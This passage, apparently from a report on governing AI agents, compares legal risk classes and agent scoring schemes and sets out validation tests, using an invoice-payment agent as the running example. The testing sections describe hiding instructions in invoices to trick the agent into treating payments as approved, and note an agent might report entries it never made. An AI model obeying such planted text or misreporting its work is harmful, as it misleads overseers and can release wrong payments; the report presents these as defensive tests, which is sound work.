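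Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could keep a risky agent in pilot status for a long time.

M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum, covers language models and still refers agencies to M-25-21. The White House list of memoranda shows no replacement for M-25-21 through June 2026.

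### The invoice agent's legal class

The invoice-payment agent probably falls outside the EU's high-risk class. It is not part of a regulated product, and matching invoices to orders is not on the Annex III list. Checking invoices for fraud would not make it a law enforcement system either, because the company would be doing this on its own behalf. The Commission gives a similar example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering.

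Yet the agent could release $300 million in payments a year. Its legal class would stay the same even if the company let it pay small invoices without the clerk's approval, or if a developer gave it permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

A seemingly smaller change could make the agent high-risk. Some suppliers are self-employed, and Annex III covers selecting self-employed people and allocating work based on their behaviour. The Commission gives the example of ranking outside lawyers by response times and performance ratings. If the company asked the invoice agent to rank freelance designers by reliability and offered the next job to the top one, that use would probably be high-risk, even if each job were worth only $500.

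### The case for and against fixed lists

The main advantage of a fixed list is that it protects people whose losses barely affect the company. If an agent misreads a CV and a good applicant gets no interview, the applicant may lose a career opportunity, while the company hires someone else. A rating based on the company's own losses would put that agent near the bottom, but the law doesn't let the company lower the agent's risk class for that reason.

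Lists are also more predictable than the supervisors' broad factors, because an AI system that ranks job applicants is in the high-risk class whichever employer uses it. Some cases are still hard to classify, especially those involving the exceptions, but the Commission's examples settle many common ones.

The approach works best for software with one purpose, such as a credit-scoring model. A general agent can take on a new purpose whenever someone types a request, so its legal class depends partly on what its users do and how its provider describes it. Lists can also become outdated. The Act provides for a yearly review of Annex III, but companies can invent new uses for agents between reviews.

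The classification takes almost no account of permissions, which is its most serious weakness for agents. An agent that can only read CVs is high-risk if it ranks applicants, while the law may impose no special duties for an agent that can delete every customer record if its purpose is to tidy up the database. Providers must manage risks and security for high-risk systems, but this requirement doesn't cover powerful agents outside that class.

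A company should therefore treat the duties attached to an agent's legal class as a minimum and separately rate the harm the agent could cause. The hiring agent needs the legal safeguards even if the company considers it immaterial, and the invoice agent needs thorough testing even though the AI Act doesn't require it.

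## Scoring schemes designed for agents

Financial supervisors list factors but leave each firm to combine them, and the EU AI Act takes almost no account of an agent's permissions. Several groups have tried to fill both gaps with scoring schemes for agents. A rater scores facts such as the agent's autonomy and access, and a fixed rule turns the scores into a number or a tier. All these schemes are voluntary, and nobody appears to have checked their scores against the harm that real agents later caused.

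The invoice-payment agent lands in the top tier under one scheme and in the bottom tier under another.

### ARC and the highest score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) has a rater score an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The last column of this table gives a reasonable set of scores for the invoice agent when the company first approves it.

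| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A department or function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps, so errors can spread | Continuous feedback loops | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions | 3 |
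| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Outside systems | 3 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise or the public | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
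| Data sensitivity | Public | Internal or confidential | Regulated or highly valuable | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | External paths | 2 |

The rater also picks one of five autonomy levels, which describe the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs everything the agent does, while an observer can only watch.

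The scores and the autonomy level then determine the tier:

- An agent is in the bottom tier if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- It is in the middle tier if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. The consultant and approver levels also lift an agent from the bottom tier to the middle in borderline cases.
- It is in the top tier if any dimension scores 3 or the user is only an observer.

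The average never helps to separate the middle tier from the bottom one, although Liu and colleagues say it does. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent in the middle or top tier. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy level, the highest score therefore decides the tier.

The rule makes the bottom tier very hard to reach. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 combinations. One leads to the bottom tier, 4,095 lead to the middle tier, and the rest lead to the top. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but even an agent that only searches the staff handbook reads internal data, so it scores 2 on data sensitivity and misses the bottom tier.

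Liu and colleagues scored a typical agent of each of seven types to illustrate the method:

| Type of agent | Average | Dimensions that score 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | Top |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | System reach, data egress | Top |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | Top |
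| Decision support system | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | Top |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | None | Middle |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | None | Middle |
| Coding assistant that only completes code | 1.17 | None | Middle |

Four types are in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. The decision support system is the best argument for the rule. It only advises people, so most of its scores are low, but it may read medical or financial records, and an average would hide that exposure.

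The transaction agent's tier seems too low. Liu and colleagues say this type executes purchases, payments and claims, yet they give it 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. By their own definitions it should score 3, which would put it in the top tier and bring the number of types there to five. Its score of 1 for reversibility also looks too low for an agent that makes payments. They do warn that small extensions would raise its tier, but a company that copied this profile for its own payment agent would start with too low a tier. Any rule based on the highest score is vulnerable to this kind of error, because one mistaken score can change the tier.

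Some parts of ARC don't directly affect the tier. A rater records whether the agent has properties such as a goal and a stopping condition, and ticks extra risk factors, such as credit decisions, which influence the recommended controls. ARC has longer lists for coding assistants, with 20 capabilities and 20 risk factors, including instructions that an attacker hides in a configuration file. These lists help the rater score the twelve dimensions sensibly.

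Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. They are responding to the concern that their rule is too restrictive, since useful new products often have one high-risk feature. They mention the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite such features.

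This is a good answer for a single agent, but it does not solve the problem of limited staff. The organization with 300 agents spends two weeks testing each one in the top tier. Testing would take 60 weeks if 30 agents were in that tier, and about 343 weeks if four in seven were, as in the illustration. The seven types are not a sample of any real organization's agents, so a company should try the rule on its own register before adopting it.

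### The Degree of Autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj use a weighted sum for the rating step of their automated register. Their Degree of Autonomy score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

where I is impact, A is autonomy and T is a score for the agent's tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only looks up information scores 1. An agent whose recommendations go to a person with authority to make important decisions scores 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation scores 10.

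To calculate T, the rater adds the weights of all the tools in the agent's declared list, however often the agent uses them. The weight is 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data, 1 for one that reads external data, 2.5 for one that writes reversibly, and 5 for one that writes irreversibly. T is capped at 20, so the highest possible R is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. An agent is in the top tier if R is at least 28.5 (75% of the maximum), in the bottom tier if R is below 15.2 (40%), and in the middle tier otherwise.

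The cap on T stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in the simulation is a document indexer with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 tools that only read internal data. If the rater simply added I × A to the tool weights, the indexer would score 2 + 30 = 32, more than the 29 for a collateral valuation agent, whose mistakes could do far more harm. With the cap and the weights, the indexer scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and stays in the bottom tier.

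Tools can add at most 8 points to R, so they can't move an agent out of the bottom tier by themselves. Narayanan and Nagaraj count this as a strength, but the limit applies to dangerous tools as well as harmless ones. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 1 and the maximum tool score gets 6 + 8 = 14, which is in the bottom tier. Four tools that send irreversible wire transfers reach the maximum tool score of 20, as do 40 tools that read internal data, so adding a fifth wire transfer tool doesn't raise the score.

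Autonomy therefore limits which tier an agent can reach. This table assumes the highest possible impact and tool scores at each level:

| Autonomy | Human oversight | Highest possible R | Highest possible tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action | 14 | Bottom |
| 2 | A person can intervene before the agent acts | 20 | Middle |
| 3 | A person reviews a log of actions each day | 26 | Middle |
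| 4 | A person sees only the exceptions | 32 | Top |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions | 38 | Top |

Level 3 is the most worrying because an agent at that level could make irreversible trades all day while its supervisor reads the log only in the evening, and it still could not reach the top tier.

The formula can also count human approval twice. An impact of 10 already assumes that nobody confirms the agent's actions. If the company adds a person who approves each action, a rater might reduce both impact, from 10 to 5, and autonomy, from 5 to 1, because the agent now only recommends. The first term of R would then fall from 30 to 3.

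Small differences in judgement can also change an agent's tier. In the simulated inventory, three of the six middle-tier agents have an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3. If a rater gave them an impact of 6, all three would drop to the bottom tier. The score of the agent that values collateral, for example, would fall from 15.8 to 14.0. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap of 20 for their simulation and say that a real organization should calibrate it with its own data.

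### The invoice agent at approval

The invoice agent has four tools that read internal data (2 points), one that reads an outside directory (1), two that write reversibly (5) and one that releases payments (5), so T is 13. Its impact is about 5, because it proposes payments to a clerk who decides. If the rater sets autonomy at 1 because the clerk approves every payment, R is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 13 = 8.2, which is well inside the bottom tier.

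A strict rater might set autonomy at 2 because the agent drafts entries and marks invoices without asking anyone. That would raise the score to 11.2, still in the bottom tier.

ARC puts the same agent in the top tier if the payment tool counts as authority to execute transactions. The agent also scores 3 on reversibility, because the company may not get the money back, and on system reach, because it connects to the bank and an outside directory. The head of accounts might argue that action authority should be 2, since the agent can't pay anyone until the clerk agrees, but the rater would have to lower all three scores to reach the middle tier.

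The results are two tiers apart mainly because the schemes treat the clerk differently. The Degree of Autonomy score assumes that human approval works. The agent gets an autonomy of 1 whether the clerk studies each invoice or approves two hundred without reading them. If the clerk reads nothing, the agent is in effect acting at autonomy 5, and R would be 20.2, in the middle tier, even with impact still at 5.

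In ARC, requiring human approval lowers an agent's autonomy scores but not its scores on the other eleven dimensions. Those dimensions mostly describe what the agent could do if nobody stopped it, so a company gets almost no credit for having a clerk who is good at catching errors.

ARC's assumption is safer for deciding how much to test. If a rating takes human review into account, as Singapore's reliance factor also does, the company may skip the tests that would check whether the review works. The assumption behind the Degree of Autonomy score becomes more reasonable once the company has evidence that the clerk catches errors. The company could then use the score to estimate the remaining risk.

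### Three other schemes

The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry body that publishes security guidance. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) starts from the worst that could happen if an AI system made a mistake or someone misused it. The rater multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organization depends on the system, and impact is the greatest plausible harm from one incident. Because the scheme multiplies its factors, improving any one of them lowers the total proportionally. If a company reduces an agent's permission score from 3 to 1, for example, the total falls by two thirds.

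The scoring instructions contain errors. The text mentions a five-point scale, but the scale shown runs from 1 to 3. An agent that can change access policies on live systems is scored 3, 2, 3 and 3. These multiply to 54, but the printed total is 48. No four scores from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of the scheme, also gives the total as 48.

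The white paper explains its three tiers with examples but gives no cut-off scores. The invoice agent might score 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permission and 2 for impact, which multiply to 36 out of a possible 81. Its criticality score would be 3 because the guidance recommends a higher score for systems that control payments. The examples closest to the invoice agent are a shop's chatbot that issues refunds and an agent that orders stock, both in the middle tier.

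The Cloud Security Alliance's examples do not fully match the rest of its text. It places a tool that screens job applicants' CVs in the middle tier, but also says that its scheme, like the EU AI Act, flags AI for employment decisions as high-risk.

*AURA*, short for Agent Autonomy Risk Assessment (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), scores individual actions. A language model proposes what could make an action risky, such as its effect on privacy or how hard it is to undo, and scores each of these dimensions from 0 to 1 in each relevant context. A person can correct the scores. The software then combines them into a weighted average on a scale from 0 to 100. With the sample cut-offs, an action below 30 goes ahead automatically, one from 30 to 60 needs some safeguard, and one above 60 goes to a person. In the worked example, an agent about to submit personal data to an unfamiliar website scores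 58, so it first has to confirm which email address to use.

An average can hide a single serious danger. Suppose a payment scores 1.0 on reversibility and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all weighted equally. The average is 28 out of 100, so the payment would go ahead automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra anticipate this problem and also measure how unevenly the risk is distributed. The payment would score 72 out of 100 on that measure, and they recommend a targeted review when a low average comes with a high variance. However, their sample cut-offs use only the average. The software allows fixed rules, and a company that adopted AURA should add one that always sends payments to a person.

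The weights can cause similar trouble. One suggested split gives 50% of the weight to general dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones, and 10% to action-specific ones. Even the worst possible score on every action-specific dimension would then add only 10 points.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose risk tiers based on autonomy, reversibility and blast radius (how much the agent can reach when it fails). They measure autonomy by the number of steps an agent takes between human checks, since each unchecked step is another chance for a harmful action. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. Nagaraj is also named on the Degree of Autonomy paper, so the two proposals are not independent.

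They set no cut-offs, and all their numerical values are illustrative. Their most useful contribution is a design rule for harms that are irreversible and greater than the organization is willing to accept. Monitoring and recovery plans are not enough for these harms. The organization has to prevent actions that could cause such harm, either by withholding the permission or by sending the action through a separate system with its own authorization.

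The paper's proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the irreversible action. The paper acknowledges that if a reviewer can stop it with probability q, the argument applies only to the remaining 1 − q. The invoice agent's clerk can refuse a payment, so the proof does not apply in full. If the clerk catches 90% of bad payments, the company must decide whether to accept the other 10%. If it can't accept them, it could remove the agent's payment tool. The agent would then prepare each payment, and the ordinary accounting software would release the money once the clerk had authorized it.

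### Combining the two rules

| Scheme | How it combines the scores | Invoice agent at approval |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (ARC) | Highest of twelve scores, adjusted for autonomy level | Top tier |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Weighted sum | 8.2 out of 38, bottom tier |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Product of four scores | 36 out of 81, similar to middle-tier examples |
| Satta Chiris and Mishra (AURA) | Weighted average for each action | Depends on the weights |
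| Nagaraj and Lee | Three factors, with no cut-offs | No tier, but may need a preventive control |

In a weighted sum, a low score on one factor can offset a high score on another. This is reasonable when the factors compensate for each other, as when a mistake matters less because staff can easily correct it. It works poorly when one factor is enough to cause serious harm. Having no memory, for example, doesn't make an agent safer if it can empty a bank account.

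A rule based on the highest score avoids this problem but can't rank the agents within a tier. An agent with a single 3 for data sensitivity gets the same result as one with twelve 3s. If 100 agents are in the top tier, the rule doesn't help testers decide which to test first.

A company could combine the approaches by first choosing a few facts that set a minimum tier, then using a weighted score to rank the agents within each tier. An agent with any irreversible tool might start in the middle tier or higher, and one that can use such a tool without approval might start in the top tier. The invoice agent could then not fall into the bottom tier, however good its other scores were. The list of facts has to stay short, or most agents will end up in the top tier again.

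### The critique of risk matrices

Organizations used simple risk scores for decades before applying them to agents. The best-known form is the risk matrix, a table that gives a problem a priority based on its likelihood and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

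Suppose a matrix rates likelihood as low below 10% a year and medium above it, and rates any loss from $100,000 to $1 million as medium. One agent has a 9% chance of losing $900,000, so its expected loss is $81,000. Another has an 11% chance of losing $110,000, so its expected loss is $12,100. The second agent gets the higher rating because its likelihood is medium, although its expected loss is less than a sixth as large.

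The errors are worst when severe problems are rare and minor ones are common. Cox showed that a risk matrix can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. This mix of problems is quite common in practice, according to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the result.

Agents may well follow a similar pattern, because a sensible company supervises its most powerful agents most closely. The Degree of Autonomy score multiplies impact by autonomy, so an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 gets the same product as one with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5. The formula therefore rates a closely supervised trading agent about the same as an unsupervised agent that sorts emails. Cox studied likelihood and severity, so the result does not transfer exactly, but autonomy resembles likelihood because it affects how often people miss a mistake.

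Another objection is to doing arithmetic with these scores, which in most of the schemes are ordinal, meaning that they show an order but not a distance. Wolters Kluwer compares multiplying such numbers to claiming that 70 degrees is twice as hot as 35. An autonomy score of 4 is riskier than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is twice as risky, which the Degree of Autonomy formula and the Cloud Security Alliance's multiplied score both assume. ARC's rule is less open to this objection because it takes the highest score instead of multiplying, but it still assumes that a 3 for data egress is as serious as a 3 for action authority.

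*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. For agents, that would mean estimating the probability and cost of each kind of failure. A company with years of payment records could do this for ordinary invoice errors. It would struggle with new attacks, because it has few past cases and attackers change their methods. Nagaraj and Lee, who favour a mathematical approach, call the lack of data for their own model the central open problem.

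Defenders of risk matrices usually reply that an organization needs only a rough ordering to decide what to examine first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which safety issues to treat first and which to leave for now. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that matrices focus decision-makers on the highest priorities and that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also points out that Cox recommended using matrices cautiously, not abandoning them, and that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper was a poor example.

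The reply is partly right, because a company that wants to find the 30 most dangerous of its 300 agents does not need to know whether one is exactly twice as risky as another. But it does need the most dangerous agents to rank near the top, and a rough ordering can fail at that too. For example, the Degree of Autonomy score puts an agent that can release $300 million a year in the bottom tier, below agents that might do much less damage.

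### Agreement between raters

A tier is also of little use if it depends on who assigns it. No one appears to have published a test of how often different people give the same agent the same tier under any of these schemes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret their dimensions differently, and they try to reduce this with detailed definitions. Their score for the transaction agent suggests that definitions alone are not enough.

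The nearest evidence comes from people classifying AI systems under EU law. Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, asked 16 people, with and without legal training, to classify systems under a draft of the AI Act. They first used the text alone, then a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a class. The tree slightly improved accuracy and agreement. People agreed less on cases that were not obvious, and the legal experts agreed with one another more than the others did.

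In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees who used an online tool to apply the final version of the Act at a company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 employees classify real systems from their own work, while the other 67 used the tool alone. Participants had trouble interpreting the legal definitions and the law's scope, but clear explanations and practical examples helped.

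Neither study tested a scoring scheme for agents, and 16 people are too few for a precise estimate. Scoring might be easier than legal classification when it relies on facts, such as how many tools can write data, but it is probably just as hard when it relies on judgement, such as whether to rate an impact 6 or 7.

A company can easily test whether its raters agree by having two people separately rate the same 20 agents, including several near a boundary between tiers. If they disagree on the tier of six agents, they should find out which scores caused the differences and add examples to the definitions. They could then repeat the test with 20 different agents, since they would remember their answers for the first set.

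## How a tier sets the depth of validation

A high-tier agent goes through more tests than a low-tier one, has more reviewers from outside the team that built it, and needs a more senior approver. The organization also permits fewer uses of the agent and reviews it more often. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025) ties the depth and frequency of review, the documentation and the approver's seniority to a model's risk rating, but lets each institution decide how much each rating requires.

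### What a higher tier adds

Canada's federal government has set some rules for how much validation a tier requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about the public and sorts them into four impact levels. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains how outside experts review them.

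In the table below, Canada's Level I counts as the bottom tier, Levels II and III as the middle, and Level IV as the top. "Published practice" means an official body has issued the rule, and "proposal" means researchers recommend it. The rows on approval and final decisions follow the directive's 2024 text.

| | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Top tier | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Check the pattern of outputs | Not specified | Malicious instructions; limits on every tool input | Narayanan and Nagaraj, proposal |
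| Recorded runs | 50 | 200 | 500 | Narayanan and Nagaraj, proposal |
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least two, with two independent reports | Government of Canada, published practice |
| Approver | None required | None at Level II; the department's deputy head at Level III | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, published practice |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system at Level II; a person at Level III | A person | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, published practice |
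| Other controls | Documentation and audit logs | Kill switch and closer monitoring | Outside validation; possibly board approval | Liu and colleagues, proposal |
| Frequency of review | Lowest | Higher | Highest | OSFI, published practice without fixed intervals |

At Level IV, the department that wants the system cannot approve it. A company could copy this rule by having its board or risk committee approve top-tier agents. At the lower levels, the Government of Canada's consultation draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require an assistant deputy minister's approval, where the directive's 2024 text requires none.

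The Canadian reviewers begin by checking the impact level. If the department's answers don't support it, the reviewers stop until the department resolves the discrepancies. Reviewers normally need five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. The guide also warns departments about reviewing each other's systems, because each might be lenient with the other.

However, the reviewers mainly assess documents and need not repeat the tests, so two independent reports could rest on the same flawed test results. The guide suggests one to three months for a review, which would be hard to manage for 30 top-tier agents. OSFI accepts internal reviewers if they are independent of the developers, so a company could save outside experts for its few most dangerous agents.

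Tiers are also a poor guide to which kinds of test an agent needs. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula puts the invoice agent in the bottom tier, where they require only a check on outputs. The company could then release the agent without testing whether the strangers' documents it reads can mislead it. It would be safer to choose the kinds of test based on the agent's tools and inputs, and use the tier to decide how many cases to run.

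### Testing more than the answers

Validators have to examine the steps an agent took as well as the result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing routine work, cases outside the agent's scope, hostile inputs, broken tools and delayed handovers. Software between the agent and its tools controls which actions the agent can take during the tests, so a mistake need not send real money.

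To test whether the invoice agent completes its task, validators give it invoices whose correct treatment they already know. They check the actual accounts, because the agent might report an entry it never made. They also check the steps it took, since an agent that skips the delivery note may still reach the right answer by luck. They repeat each case to see how consistent the agent is. If it handles a given invoice correctly 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row.

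Limits on tool inputs need separate tests. If the payment tool would pay $1 million against a $1,000 invoice, only the agent's judgement prevents that payment. The tool should also reject a negative amount, an unknown bank account or a second payment of the same invoice. Validators should send such requests directly to the tool as well as through the agent, because a well-behaved agent may never make them.

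To test how an agent handles malicious instructions, validators can hide text in an invoice that tells it to treat the payment as already approved. They should vary the wording and position, as an attacker would. Hsu and colleagues recommend counting the forbidden actions the agent attempted as well as those the controls blocked. An agent that tries to obey the hidden text is unsafe even if the bank's payment limit stops the payment.

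Tools also fail in ways that can lead an agent to make mistakes. The purchasing system might time out or return last week's data. Worse, a payment tool might send the money but then report an error. An agent that simply tries again would pay the supplier twice, so validators should check that it looks for the first payment before doing anything else.

The agent should hand some cases to a person. If a tax demand arrives in the invoice mailbox, the agent should recognize that the demand is outside its scope and stop, even if no rule mentions tax demands. Validators can measure how quickly the clerk responds, whether the clerk receives enough information to take over, and what the agent does while it waits.

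Finally, validators need to test the clerk's review. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. For example, the clerk might see a proposed payment of $9,500 for an invoice of $5,900. Suppose the clerk catches 36 of 40 planted errors, or 90%. With only 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 76% to 97%. Approval times and refusal rates can provide further evidence.

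These tests could be used to punish staff, so Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections. They also leave open whether a clerk who catches planted errors will catch unusual real ones.

Validators should set the minimum results before testing starts. For some requirements, a single failure should block release. For example, the company should not release the invoice agent if it even once attempts a payment to an account supplied by a hidden instruction, even if it completes 99% of its tasks.

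### How much 500 clean runs can prove

A recorded run is one complete attempt at a task, with the steps logged. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the minimums of 500, 200 and 50 runs to establish an agent's normal reasoning, so that later monitoring could detect drift. The runs can also be used to measure failure rates if someone checks every result, although Narayanan and Nagaraj did not choose the minimums for that purpose.

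Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If the true rate were any higher, there would be more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| Tier | Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible wrong payments per 10,000 |
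|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Middle | 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| Bottom | 50 | 5.8% | 580 |

The last column gives the highest plausible number of wrong payments given the test results, and the true number may be much lower. For the bank that pays 60,000 invoices a year, averaging $5,000 each, an error rate of 0.6% would mean about 360 wrong proposals worth $1.8 million. If the clerk caught 90% of them, 36 would get through. The clerk might catch fewer, because a convincing forgery can fool both the agent and a person.

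A single failure in 500 runs would raise the upper bound to about 0.95%. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is half a year's invoices. Testing on that scale is rarely practical, so the bank also needs controls that limit the damage, such as a maximum payment.

The figures also assume that someone checks all 500 results, by hand or against known answers. Narayanan and Nagaraj require human review of only 10% of the runs. If nobody checks the rest, the top tier has 50 checked runs and an upper bound of 5.8%.

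Realistic cases matter as much as the number of runs. Suppose 2% of real invoices are unusual, perhaps because they combine several deliveries, and the agent gets a fifth of those wrong. It would make 40 mistakes per 10,000 invoices. If the tests include only ordinary invoices, even 5,000 runs won't reveal the problem. A random sample of 500 real invoices would include about ten unusual ones and produce about two mistakes, but there is a 13% chance it would produce none. A separate test of 100 unusual invoices would almost certainly reveal the problem, because the agent would get about 20 of them wrong.

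Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. If validators run 50 invoices ten times each and the agent treats each invoice the same way every time, the 500 runs give them evidence about only 50 cases.

The calculation also doesn't work for attacks. A fraudster who finds a hidden instruction that works will keep using it, so a trick that succeeded once in 500 tests could succeed in every forged invoice. Validators should therefore treat any successful attack as a fault to fix, not as a 0.2% failure rate.

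### Agent Reliability Profiles

An Agent Reliability Profile is a proposed standard record of what an organization claims about one agent and how well it has tested that claim. Hsu and colleagues published it as a working draft in September 2026, with backing from the non-profit MLCommons. It has no pilot results yet.

Each profile claims that an agent works reliably within four limits:

- its autonomy, on a scale from T0 (it cannot act) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time);
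- its domain, meaning the task, data, customers and jurisdiction;
- the classes of action that it may and may not take;
- the controls around it, such as approval steps and restricted logins.

The claim covers one agent as a particular organization has set it up. The same product with different permissions needs a different profile.

One example is a bank's agent that examines alerts about possible money laundering:

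| Part of the profile | The alert agent |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | T2: it works through each alert, but an analyst approves the outcome |
| Domain | Retail alerts about rapid movement of funds, or about structuring (splitting transactions to avoid reporting limits) |
| Permitted actions | Read case data, analyse it, draft an account of the case and recommend an outcome |
| Prohibited actions | Close a case, file a report with a regulator, freeze an account or contact a customer |
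| Controls | Analyst approval, read-only access to customer data and a complete record of each run |
| Absolute conditions | No invented facts in a draft and no attempt at a prohibited filing, outcome or customer contact, among others |
| Validity | One month, or until a material change |

The bank could support this claim at one of three assurance levels. At Level 1, software compares the bank's documents with the agent's settings without running the agent, and a named owner signs the result. The comparison could still reveal, for instance, that the agent's login can edit customer data that the policy describes as read-only.

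At Level 2, the bank runs tests in its own environment. Testers might give the agent an alert about laundering through trade invoices, which is outside its domain, and check that it stops. They would also examine the approval log. If analysts accept every recommendation within seconds, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as T3, meaning it handles the whole task and asks for help only when necessary.

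At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. Each of the four limits gets its own level, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of the four. If an outside firm has verified the agent's permitted actions but the bank has only asserted the agent's autonomy, the headline is Level 1. A separate label shows whether the agent has been tested on a shared benchmark, which allows comparison between banks but provides less evidence about how the agent behaves in its own setting.

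Profiles could save the most work where many agents run on one platform. The platform gets its own profile, which sets limits on what any agent built there can do. For example, the limits might prevent every agent from using tools outside an approved list or reaching another department's data. An independent assessor verifies the limits once, and every agent's profile refers to that verification. A company with 280 agents on one platform would then not have to test the same access controls 280 times. The agents' own profiles can stay at Level 1, and software can generate most of their content from the platform's records.

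The shared evidence covers only containment. It could show that the invoice agent cannot pay anyone without approval, but not that the agent matches invoices correctly, so the company would still have to test that. Sharing the platform also means that a fault in its controls would undermine all 280 profiles at once. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to test such a platform thoroughly enough.

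### Agents from vendors who keep their design secret

If the company buys the invoice agent, the vendor may refuse to disclose the agent's instructions or base model. Banks have long had this problem with conventional models. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or method, but still recommends validating the product and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. That guidance excludes agents, but the same approach works for them.

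Most of the tests described above don't require knowing how the agent is designed. The company has its own invoices and controls its own tools, so it can give the agent forged documents and a dummy payment tool. But the company can't see why the agent fails, which makes it harder to predict which other cases will go wrong. It also can't see whether the agent passes data to other services on the vendor's side.

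A vendor's test results are useful but incomplete. Hsu and colleagues describe a bank that buys an agent to sort out problem payments. The vendor can show that the agent reconciles records reliably, but not what the bank's login allows the agent to do. Good vendor evidence might let the bank run fewer tests of basic skill, but the bank still has to test its own settings.

A company should ask for more access before signing the contract. Under the directive of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the government keeps the right to access and test proprietary systems when an audit or investigation requires it, and to bring in outside reviewers. A small company may not have the bargaining power for that, but it could still ask for a test account, a log of every tool call and notice of changes. If the vendor refuses, the company can block the agent's access to the payment tool and use the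 agent only to draft entries.

### Use before validation is complete

Some organizations will want to use an agent before validators have finished. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows this for conventional models and recommends explaining the model's limitations to the people concerned. OSFI lets institutions start with a temporary rating and confirm it during review or approval. It also accepts approval despite known weaknesses if the institution adds safeguards or justifies the use. Justification alone is too lenient for an agent with a tool whose actions cannot be reversed, because it does not recover lost money.

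Narayanan and Nagaraj's stricter validation gate allows no early use outside development. This removes the temptation to let a trial continue indefinitely but makes realistic test cases harder to get.

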